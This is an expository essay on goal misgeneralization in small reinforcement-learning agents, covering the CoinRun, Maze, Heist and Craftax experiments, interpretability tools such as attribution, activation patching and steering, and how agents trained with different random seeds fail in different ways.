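The strength of each detector's signal also matters. Suppose the wall's detector gives 3 where the coin's gives 1, perhaps because a wall fills more of the screen, and both weights start at zero. After training, the wall contributes 1.8 of the 2 points and the coin only 0.2. This arithmetic is too simple to describe a real network, which has far more weights, but it shows how a critic could come to rely mostly on the wall without any level rewarding it for doing so.

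The same arithmetic suggests why a few misplaced coins help so much. Suppose 2 percent of the relevant frames show a coin alone, where the estimate should rise by 2, and another 2 percent show a wall alone, where it should not rise. The average error gains two terms, 0.02(a − 2)² and 0.02b², and is zero only when a = 2 and b = 0. The wall-only rule has an error of 0.16 and the +1/+1 rule an error of 0.04. These errors are small, but they always push in the same direction, and training lasts 200 million steps.

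### The same tools on the new levels

jbkjr and Langosco went back to the original tools and applied them to levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also let the factorization method choose a new set of directions from the new frames. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly picked out coins. Now there were coins among the top examples for several directions, in some cases together with saws and in others with colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but the sensitivity seemed to depend on what was around it.

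That fits a rule like the fourth one in the table, but it also fits several less interesting explanations, which Jacob Hilton set out in a comment under the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he had reservations about the evidence from inside the network. He assumed this network was the one his own group had published.

Hilton's group had trained the network on the original CoinRun, but the new levels came from a later version in Procgen, a collection of randomly generated games. The later version lacks the gray squares that show the agent's speed, so the frames were unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to the coin. This could matter especially for the coin direction, which also responded to one of those squares. Hilton pointed out that his group had published weights for both versions, so anyone could check how much difference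 this made.

He also noted that jbkjr and Langosco had used the new levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The old coin direction might still have had some positive attribution, but too little for the method to select it again. Keeping the old directions and computing only the attributions on the new levels would show whether it did.

Even if the old direction had lost its attribution, the cause could have been a drop in either the activation or the average gradient, since attribution is the product of the two. Suppose the coin direction has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 on ordinary levels, for an attribution of 2. On the new levels, the attribution might be 0.5 because the activation has dropped to 1, meaning the lower layers no longer detect the coin properly. Or the activation might still be 4 and the gradient only 0.125, meaning the lower layers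 detect the coin as well as before but the upper layers use that information less. Hilton guessed that it was a mixture of the two. Recording the activation and the gradient separately would test this, but nobody in the thread reports doing so.

The coin feature may also be split across fewer directions than it appears to be. The tools label a direction by its most extreme examples, and as Hilton pointed out, coins may appear in most of those examples even if the direction gives them only a small weight. Several directions can therefore have coins among their top examples without all being coin detectors.

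jbkjr and Langosco got a clearer result by plotting the value estimate over one whole episode. It may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose much more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end. One episode is not much evidence, and adamShimi asked whether they had tried others.

### What the critic values and what the actor does

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues gave stronger evidence for this. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This critic looks like the wall-only rule in the table above. It doesn't fit the fourth rule, under which removing the coin from the end of the level would lower the estimate.

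The group also made attribution maps for this critic from the simple pixel gradients described earlier. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the group could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin was somewhat important. They needed the comparison of images to measure the coin's effect, and that comparison uses only the critic's inputs and outputs.

The critic assigns a high value to the wall, but the actor simply moves right, as the experiment with the permeable wall showed. If the actor were heading for what the critic values, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through, but it kept going right in all 114 trials. With no exceptions in that many trials, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 percent. Neither the critic's output nor the actor's therefore tracks the coin.

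The two outputs can differ like this even when they share most of the network. In Hilton and colleagues' network, they share everything but the last layer, which turns 512 activations into ten outputs. Call those activations h, the critic's weights v, and the weights for action a uₐ. Leaving out constants,

V = v·h and π(a) = exp(uₐ·h) / Σ exp(u_b·h)

where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all nine actions. Suppose a coin changes h by an amount d. The value estimate changes by v·d. The action probabilities change only if uₐ·d is different for different actions, because adding the same number to all nine scores cancels out. A coin can therefore raise the value estimate a good deal and have no effect at all on the next move.

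The critic also needs information that the actor doesn't. On a clear, flat stretch, the best move is to run right whether the coin is 5 steps away or 50. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted reward is 99.5 percent of its full value at 5 steps and 95.1 percent at 50, so the critic has to distinguish the two cases.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the actor's task, choosing actions, and the critic's task, predicting future reward, favor different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen games with PPO, the algorithm behind the CoinRun agents, and gave the actor and the critic separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the actor's activations contained 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35 percent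 more. Information about which action led from one frame to the next rose by 23 percent in the actor and fell by 48 percent in the critic. These figures don't describe the CoinRun agents discussed here, because those agents had shared layers.

The critic is relevant to behavior, since Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences which experiences the agent collects during training. But Hilton and colleagues selected their directions by their effect on the value estimate rather than on the next move.

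Integrated gradients can also explain the actor's outputs. That would be closer to the question, but on ordinary levels it would have the same problem. If a coin ahead makes "right" more probable, the agent may be heading for the coin, or the coin may just be a familiar part of a scene in which running right works. To tell which, one has to put the coin behind the agent, and then it is easier to watch what the agent does than to compute attributions.

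It is also important to keep track of which network each result came from.

| Test | Network | Output examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display on ordinary levels | Hilton and colleagues' | Critic | Coin raises the estimate |
| Display on levels with moved coins (jbkjr and Langosco) | Hilton and colleagues', according to Hilton | Critic | Coin generally loses its positive attribution |
| Play with moved coins (jbkjr and Langosco) | Hilton and colleagues' | Actor | Agent skips the coin |
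| Play with moved coins (Koch and colleagues) | Their own | Actor | Agent skips the coin |
| 950 images (Langosco and colleagues) | Their own | Critic | Coin makes no discernible difference |
| Permeable wall (Langosco and colleagues) | Their own | Actor and critic | Critic favors the wall, actor runs through it |

The test with 950 images was run on a different network from the one with the well-documented coin detector, and no coin detector has been published for the tested network. So "the coin raises the estimate" and "the coin makes no difference" may be true of two different critics, although the two networks' actors behaved alike.

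### Scoring the case

The case clearly fails the first of the five tests for a mechanistic explanation. The display located a direction that affects the critic's estimate, but nobody used it to find which part of the network produces the decision to keep running right. Hilton and colleagues' editing experiment covered saws and left-moving enemies, but not the coin. Removing the coin direction in the same way would show whether the agent can still finish ordinary levels without it. If the agent simply runs right, the edit should make little difference.

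The display didn't lead anyone to predict the failure either. People discovered it by moving the coin, and predicting it from the network's internals was still on Nanda's list of open problems a year and a half later. The behavioral rule "run right and avoid obstacles" is a much better predictor. It implies that the agent will miss coins off its path, collect those on it, and go through a wall that doesn't stop it.

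Every successful repair so far has used more training and left the faulty computation unidentified. One repair added misplaced coins. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Aligned AI, used another. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no reward there. A proprietary algorithm then compared the new frames with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person could choose the correct reward by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, up from 59.13 percent. An agent trained on the average of both candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42 percent. This fits the calculation with the coin and the wall, where the training data leave several answers possible and a small amount of outside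 information is enough to choose between them. But the new training could change weights anywhere in the network, so its success doesn't show which ones caused the failure.

Researchers were most successful at ruling out rival explanations, and they did so almost entirely through behavioral experiments. The permeable wall distinguished "run right" from "run to the wall", and Shah and colleagues' replication showed that the failure persists with memory and many more levels. It is still unclear whether the coin has a small influence on the actor, because the results with invisible coins conflict. Koch and colleagues suggest that training favored running right because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just has to move as far right as it can, but this is only a hypothesis.

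The behavioral rule also explains why the agent succeeds on ordinary levels, where running right leads to the coin, but not how it avoids obstacles. A mechanistic account would have to explain how the network times a jump over a saw, which it still does when the coin has moved, and why agents trained with more misplaced coins seem to have died or got stuck more often.

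## Does finding the responsible parts explain the failure?

Nobody has found the part of the CoinRun network that keeps the agent running past the coin. Researchers got further with a maze-solving agent that fails in a similar way. They found channels that affect where it goes and could often redirect it by changing a single activation. The maze agent is therefore a good case for asking how much finding the parts involved in a failure helps us understand it.

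### The cheese or the corner

In Maze, another of the Procgen games, a mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on it. For the first, the cheese was always in the top-right square. For the second, it was somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. When they then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, the first network ignored it and went to the corner. Networks trained with larger regions did better, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. (The game is easy to adapt, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a version with colored shapes.)

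Most later work concerns the fifth network, which was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and is about ten times the size of the CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues analyzed. In the new mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

This failure is stranger than skipping the coin in CoinRun, where going right earned the full reward on every training level. Going to the corner isn't enough here, because the cheese may still be several squares away. The network therefore had to learn some way of finding cheese, and the training mazes left open only what it would do when the cheese was far from the corner.

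In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict which way the agent would go. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split. The group calls the square where they split the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

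They then fitted a formula for the probability p of reaching the cheese:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between those two. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to get the cheese as any of these distances grows. On mazes not used for fitting, the formula predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese", a reduction in errors of about 38 percent. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it, while dropping either of the others lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

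The third distance is odd, because a mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient agent's choices would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suspect that it does influence the agent, but they are less sure of this than of the step count's influence. The behavior can look strange. In mazes shown in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier forum post by the same team, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but passed up a two-square detour when the cheese was farther from the corner.

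The formula only partly explains the network's behavior, since it mispredicts more than one maze in six. It also doesn't show what the network computes. The network might behave this way because it measures distances, or because its response to cheese is weaker in parts of the maze where training never rewarded it.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. A member of the group noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the group moved the cheese, the positive spot moved with it. They found ten more channels like this by eye.

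To test whether the agent uses these channels, they used activation patching, which they call resampling, to replace the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it was somewhere else. So the channels affect the agent's choice, mainly through the cheese's location.

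A second comparison gave a less clear result. The group measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all the open squares of 30 mazes, then repeated the test with 11 other random channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters only for the first group of channels, as it should. But about 70 percent of their effect remains when the location is right, so these channels must also carry other information. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels, and that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few at important squares. The second point is reasonable, because the mouse has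 few choices to make in a corridor.

The most striking experiment was an edit by hand. The group set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and computed

P = (π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(aₜ))^(1/t)

where a₁ to aₜ are the moves on the direct path to the target and π is the probability that the agent gives each one. On 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 completes a ten-move path without any other move about 2.6 percent of the time, and at 0.647 the figure is 1.3 percent. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the corner.

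Putting real cheese on the target square steered the agent better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of finding cheese that they did not identify. That is plausible, but some of the shortfall could also come from the crudeness of the edit. It writes the same number at one position in each channel it changes, whereas real cheese produces a pattern across neighboring positions, at different strengths in different channels.

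### What the cheese channels leave out

The 11 channels help explain how the agent finds cheese when it goes for it. The experiments explain much less about the failure, which is that the agent often doesn't go for the cheese. When the group copied activations into the channels from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent went to the corner instead of that location, as it often does when real cheese is there. The channels can therefore carry a location that the rest of the network doesn't act on.

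Two further experiments support the same conclusion. The group computed a "cheese vector" by taking the layer's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those in the same maze without it. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They computed a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and one without. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent go there less. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector might have repaired the original failure, but only the opposite edits had an effect, and they made the failure worse.

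The group's best guess is that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the later layers. If those layers already receive a clear signal, strengthening it would add nothing. On that reading, the agent detects the cheese but misses it for some other reason.

A reader of the forum post asked why the group described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might simply record where the cheese is. A team member answered that any motivation in a network must eventually reduce to operations that don't look like motivation, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as redirecting it. This is a fair defense of the word, but if the channel records a location, something else determines whether the agent goes there, and explaining the failure requires understanding that other part. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving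 policy network*, the group did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to explain the behavior of a network from the same set. In one maze, the agent headed for the corner although a gradient map showed a strong response near the cheese. This led them to wonder whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent visits first on its way to the cheese. If so, an agent that starts in the corner should turn toward the cheese. When they started the agent there, it moved down with a probability of about 51 percent and left, toward the cheese, with a probability below 10 percent. This result casts doubt on the subgoal explanation.

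They also built two viewing tools that group the positions in a layer by their activations in all channels at once. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, corners and straight paths. In the layer that contains channel 55, the groups no longer made much sense. Seven more convolutional layers follow, and somewhere in them the network has to turn the location of the cheese into a direction to move.

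### A channel that signals "go up"

A course project published in July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, started from the other end of the same network. The experimenter built two mazes that differed in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. Parts of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not carry that difference, so the experimenter looked for parts that changed a lot.

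Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out because, in the two mazes and their rotations, its activations added up to about 36 when the path to the cheese led up and to at most 10.4 when it led in any other direction. Only the final dense layers come after that layer, so the channel is close to the choice of action.

The experimenter then collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In all of them, the mouse stood on a decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. The table gives the percentage of mazes in each case.

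| What happened | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese was up, agent went up | 99.5 | 34.7 |
| Cheese was up, agent went another way | 0 | 4.4 |
| Corner was up, agent went up | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| Corner was up, agent went another way | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent went up in 99.7 percent of the first set and 95.1 percent of the second, so it reacted similarly to a high value in both. But the cheese was up in 99.5 percent of the first set and only 39.1 percent of the second. With the CoinRun detector, it was unclear whether the lower layers had stopped detecting the coin or the upper layers had stopped using that information. Here the problem seems to lie in what activates the channel, because the layers after it behave much as they did before. A second channel, number 73, showed nearly the same pattern for "right". The experimenter warns that the contrast is probably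 exaggerated, since decision squares in the first set are closer to the cheese on average.

These percentages show only that high values and upward moves occur together. Other channels that signal "up" were probably active in the same mazes and could have caused the moves. To test whether channel 121 caused them, the experimenter set it to zero and let the edited and unedited agents play the same 1,000 mazes. These mazes were smaller, 15 by 15, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so that going up was rarely useful.

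| | Unedited agent found the cheese | Unedited agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited agent found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited agent did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The edit raised the success rate from 40 to 52 percent. It repaired about 27 percent of the failures (15.7 out of 57.9) and broke about 9 percent of the successes (3.5 out of 40.1). The published failure and success rates add up to 98 percent instead of 100, but this hardly affects the comparison.

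The edited agent gained 157 mazes and lost 35, a net improvement too large to be chance. The separate rates of repair and damage are less certain. If the agents drew their moves at random, as they normally do, two runs of the unedited agent would also differ in some mazes, so some of the apparent repairs and damage would be noise. Comparing two such runs would show how much.

This comes closer to a repair than anything in the CoinRun case, and it locates part of the cause. But as the experimenter acknowledges, it replaces the question "How does goal misgeneralization happen?" with another that is still unanswered, "Why do the components activate on the path to the top right?"

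The first table shows that channel 121 followed the cheese in almost all of the training mazes. Since the cheese and the corner are in different directions on a decision square by definition, the channel can't merely have learned the way to the corner. An explanation therefore has to account for why the channel follows the cheese when the cheese is near the corner but often follows the corner when it isn't. This switch matches the behavioral statistics, where the distance from cheese to corner was the best predictor, but the match doesn't explain what computation produces it.

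The experimenter proposes that many components each push for an action, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes. The agent then takes the path with the larger total. This explanation is sensible, but it could fit almost any result unless the experimenter also specifies how strongly each component pushes in a given maze.

The experimenter also offers what they call a wild guess about training. The network may first have learned to go to the corner, which earns some reward, and then learned to look for cheese. Training stopped once it succeeded every time, before it had unlearned going to the corner. This resembles Nanda's idea of "vestigial organs". Copies of the network saved during training could test the guess. If it is right, channel 121 should follow the corner in the early copies even when the cheese is nearby.

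### When either of two parts is enough

Setting channel 121 to zero left 73 percent of the failures in place, but this doesn't show that those failures have another cause.

As with the two components that both favored jumping, either of two detectors, A and B, might be enough on its own to send the agent to the corner. If we score each detector by how much of the failure disappears when we remove only that one, both score zero, even though removing both ends the failure.

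The reverse can happen as well. If the failure needs both detectors, removing either one ends it.

| Detectors left in place | Failure if either is enough | Failure if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| B only | Yes | No |
| A only | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |
| Sum of the two single-removal scores | 0 | 2 |

Even a complete list of single ablations doesn't give each part's share of responsibility for a failure. In both columns, the two detectors together account for the whole failure, so their shares should add up to 1, but their scores add up to 0 in one column and 2 in the other.

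One remedy is to remove parts in groups, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer with 128 channels has 8,128 pairs, 341,376 sets of three and about 2 quadrillion sets of 11, not counting groups that span layers. Researchers therefore have to guess which parts belong together. Mini and colleagues grouped channels that looked alike, which is reasonable, but a channel can act as a backup for another without resembling it.

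There are signs of redundancy throughout this network. When the team set channel 55 to zero, the agent sought the cheese only slightly less, although a single large activation there could send it across the maze. Hilton and colleagues' saw edit also had a limited effect, causing far fewer deaths than complete blindness to saws. Other channels besides 121 also seem to signal "up". The experimenter's list of the ten most affected channels includes another labeled "up" and two labeled "up" in combination with a second direction.

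The experimenter also tried a larger group, setting the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes to zero at once. This changed the agent's preferences at many squares, but it would still have gone to the cheese. The test is hard to interpret because some of these channels never come near zero in normal play. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs they never received in training. Replacing each channel's activations with typical values from other mazes would be a fairer way to remove it. It would be useful to do this for all the "up" channels together in the mazes where removing channel 121 alone made no difference. If most of those failures disappeared, redundancy would probably explain why removing channel 121 alone hadn't fixed them.

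Even after finding every responsible channel, the experimenter would know which channels have to be active for the agent to go to the corner, but not why they are active in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

### Is control enough?

An engineer might value an edit that sends the agent to the right place even if nobody knows why it works. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* makes a general case for editing a network's internal representations, which it says promises "lightweight, adaptable, and granular control". Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in this being true. The paper also acknowledges that the usual method, adding a fixed vector to the activations, works when a concept lies along a straight line in the network's representations, and some concepts may not. The maze experiments support a modest version of the claim. Mini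 and colleagues redirected the agent without retraining it, long before anyone could explain how it chooses between the cheese and the corner.

Another small agent, with about 5 million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. An experimenter trained probes to predict from the agent's activations what it would gather, make or achieve next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations. The sensible next step is often obvious from the state of the game, so the probes' accuracy was no evidence that the agent represents a goal internally. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions also didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

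The experimenter then retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows. Copying the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most, out of 5 million, back into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This is impressive control, but training found the weights, and nobody had to know what they compute. The experimenter thinks the agent has something like reflexes tied to particular goals, and saw no sign of a general planning ability that could be redirected to a new goal.

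The study of the Heist agent, which collects keys in a fixed order, includes both kinds of intervention. In a maze without locks, where any object was within reach, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94 percent of the time. But the experimenter found it hard to predict which number would lead to which object, and had to try a range of values.

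A second intervention used a pattern in the network's activations. Strongly negative activations seemed to mark the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected each object. If so, setting the activations in a region to zero should make the agent stay away from it. The agent went to the one region left unedited every time. It also avoided the edited regions after the experimenter had shuffled the objects, so the effect depended on the place and not on the object there. In this case, understanding even part of the mechanism let the experimenter choose what to change and predict the result, which trial and error with a constant had not done. The mechanism doesn't explain why the agent prefers the blue key when no lock forces it to, but that preference has a straightforward explanation in the agent's training, where the blue key always came first.

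So control can come without an explanation, and it can be useful when people know which situations cause the failure and can check the side effects. The edit to channel 121 shows how much depends on those conditions. Let s be the share of mazes in which the unedited agent succeeds. If the edit always repaired 27.1 percent of failures and broke 8.7 percent of successes, it would change the success rate by

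0.271(1 − s) − 0.087s

The gain is positive only when s is below about 76 percent. The agent found the cheese in 40 percent of the test mazes, so the edit helped a good deal. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, where the agent succeeded 71.4 percent of the time, the gain would be about 1.5 points. In the training mazes, where it almost always succeeds, the edit could only hurt or make no difference.

Even that result overstates how well the edit works, because the experimenter chose test mazes in which going up is usually wrong. In mazes where the cheese is as likely to be up as anywhere else, the edit would probably fix fewer failures and turn more successes into failures. Using it only where it helps would require knowing in advance when channel 121 will track the corner instead of the cheese.

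## Do identically trained networks fail for the same reason?

The findings about channels 55 and 121 come from one trained network. If Langosco and colleagues had trained it again from different initial weights, channel 121 would probably not have signaled "up", because nothing in training ties a job to a particular channel number. That wouldn't matter much if another channel did the same job, but the new network might also have gone to the corner for a different reason, or not gone there at all.

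The only way to find out whether identically trained networks fail for the same reason is to train the same agent many times, which takes a lot of compute. Two researchers did this for a simpler maze agent that seemed to have an obvious preference.

### A preference for yellow

In this experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line at a random place in each maze. They then tested the agent in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach it). The natural explanation is that the agent responds more to color than to shape.

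Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek tested this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed a problem with the original mazes, which the game draws at 512 by 512 pixels but the agent sees shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent. So the agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

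They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several were competent and had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The shift toward the line is odd if agents simply follow color, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

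### Two ways to see yellow

An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and both work equally well in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek infer that each agent comes to rely on one of the two more or less arbitrarily.

The table shows what this predicts on a black background, for agents that rely entirely on one grid.

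| Test | Agent that relies on red | Agent that relies on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

When an agent sees both objects, they look equally bright to it, so shape may determine which one it takes. An agent that relies on green should therefore take the gem in the first test and may well take the line in the second. A researcher would conclude that it follows color after running only the first test, but shape after running only the second.

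With the game's usual textured backgrounds, the red line did not divide the agents as the green line did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textures, whose colors are not spread evenly over the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, though many fell in between and seemed to use both grids.

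If the explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, with an R² of 0.56, so agents' choices in one test account for 56 percent of the variation between agents in the other. Each agent played 1,000 levels per test, so sampling error can explain little of the remaining 44 percent. Some of it may arise because the relationship isn't a straight line, but some agents don't fit the explanation at all. Agent-8894 (the number is its random seed) preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, whereas an agent that simply relied on green would have preferred the gem to the red line.

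Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel of the image. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the gem, even though the yellow line looks identical to the training line in the red channel. The researchers say they can't explain this. The yellow line also appears in the green channel, where the goal never appeared in training, and this may attract some agents and repel others depending on their initial weights, but nobody has tested this.

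All of this evidence is behavioral. Nobody looked inside the networks to see which grid they used, although this would be fairly easy to check. The first layer of such a network has separate weights for red, green and blue. Setting the green weights to zero should stop an agent that relies on green from detecting the yellow gem, and make little difference to one that relies on red.

### One agent in 512

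The pair also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure color, but it strongly preferred purple lines.

Reliance on blue would explain Agent-439's choice, because white contains blue and yellow doesn't. But Agent-1278 also behaved as if it relied on blue. It strongly preferred blue lines and broke down when choosing between a red line and a green one. By the same reasoning, it should have shared Agent-439's preference, and it is not clear why it didn't.

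Rare agents like these are easy to miss. If 1 training run in 512 produces a certain kind of agent, training 100 agents gives about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one, and training ten gives about a 2 percent chance. Langosco and colleagues described the preference for the yellow gem as consistent across several seeds, but an agent trained with another seed might not share it.

### Shared causes and accidents

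The wider problem is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* as a property of the whole training procedure. A procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Because it selects only for that performance, which one it returns is arbitrary.

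D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. In one of their examples, doctors had marked suspicious skin lesions with ink before photographing them. A network that ignores the ink will score worse on such photographs than one that uses it, so any network that does well on them should have the same defect. With underspecification, networks trained in the same way can have different defects. To look for this, the researchers changed only arbitrary details such as the seed, checked that ordinary test scores stayed the same, and then ran tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. Results on those tests varied between networks in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language processing.

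The agent that runs past the moved coin falls between these two cases. Its reward left open whether it would learn to seek the coin or to run right, yet agents trained separately by several groups tended to make the same mistake. Something common to their training, such as the network's design or the training algorithm, must therefore favor running right.

The yellow-line agents show both kinds of cause. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so in every run the agent can learn to rely on either color, and chance seems to decide which. As in the calculation with the coin and the wall, training fixes only the sum of an agent's responses to red and green, so whichever response is larger at the start can still be larger at the end. The best explanation for why one agent relies on red and another on green may be that their initial weights differed slightly.

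A correct internal explanation of one agent's failure may therefore not apply to another agent trained the same way. Retraining with many seeds is the practical way to separate causes that all runs share from causes specific to one run. Features of the failure that stay the same across runs probably come from shared causes, and those that vary come from the individual run.

### Opening many networks at once

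In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses and examined the networks' internals. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, or failed both conditions, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy.

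The group then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as ")(". Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them. A few accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. The number of layers explained part of this variation, since networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. Deeper networks learned either the nesting rule or the equal-count rule, depending on their training settings and seed.

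Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from how its attention heads behaved on ordinary strings. If a head's attention differed at the places where the nesting went wrong, the network usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings too. Nobody managed this kind of advance prediction for the coin agent. But when the group removed such heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. They needed a large population of networks to show that the attention pattern was a reliable sign of what a network would do.

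Even networks that never make a mistake can differ inside. For *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 were 100 percent accurate. They used activation patching to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer at least 90 percent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models that differed only in their seed needed two or three attention heads for the sentence-completing task with Mary and John, at a threshold of 95 percent. Some of these differences may be small, since a set that succeeds 94 percent of the time misses that threshold and one that succeeds 96 percent of the time passes. In one language model, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back to two during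 the second half of training.

Whether two networks work "the same way" also depends on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers rarely say whether they mean similar features, similar circuits or a similar overall algorithm. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues discuss evidence that a broad mechanism can persist while the neurons that carry it out change. They conclude that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same between networks. That is good advice for explaining a skill, but such a description can leave out what matters for a failure. All the yellow-line agents could fit the description "looks for a bright object in the color grids", but to predict which object an agent will choose in a new maze, one has to know which grid it looks in, and this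 varies between agents.

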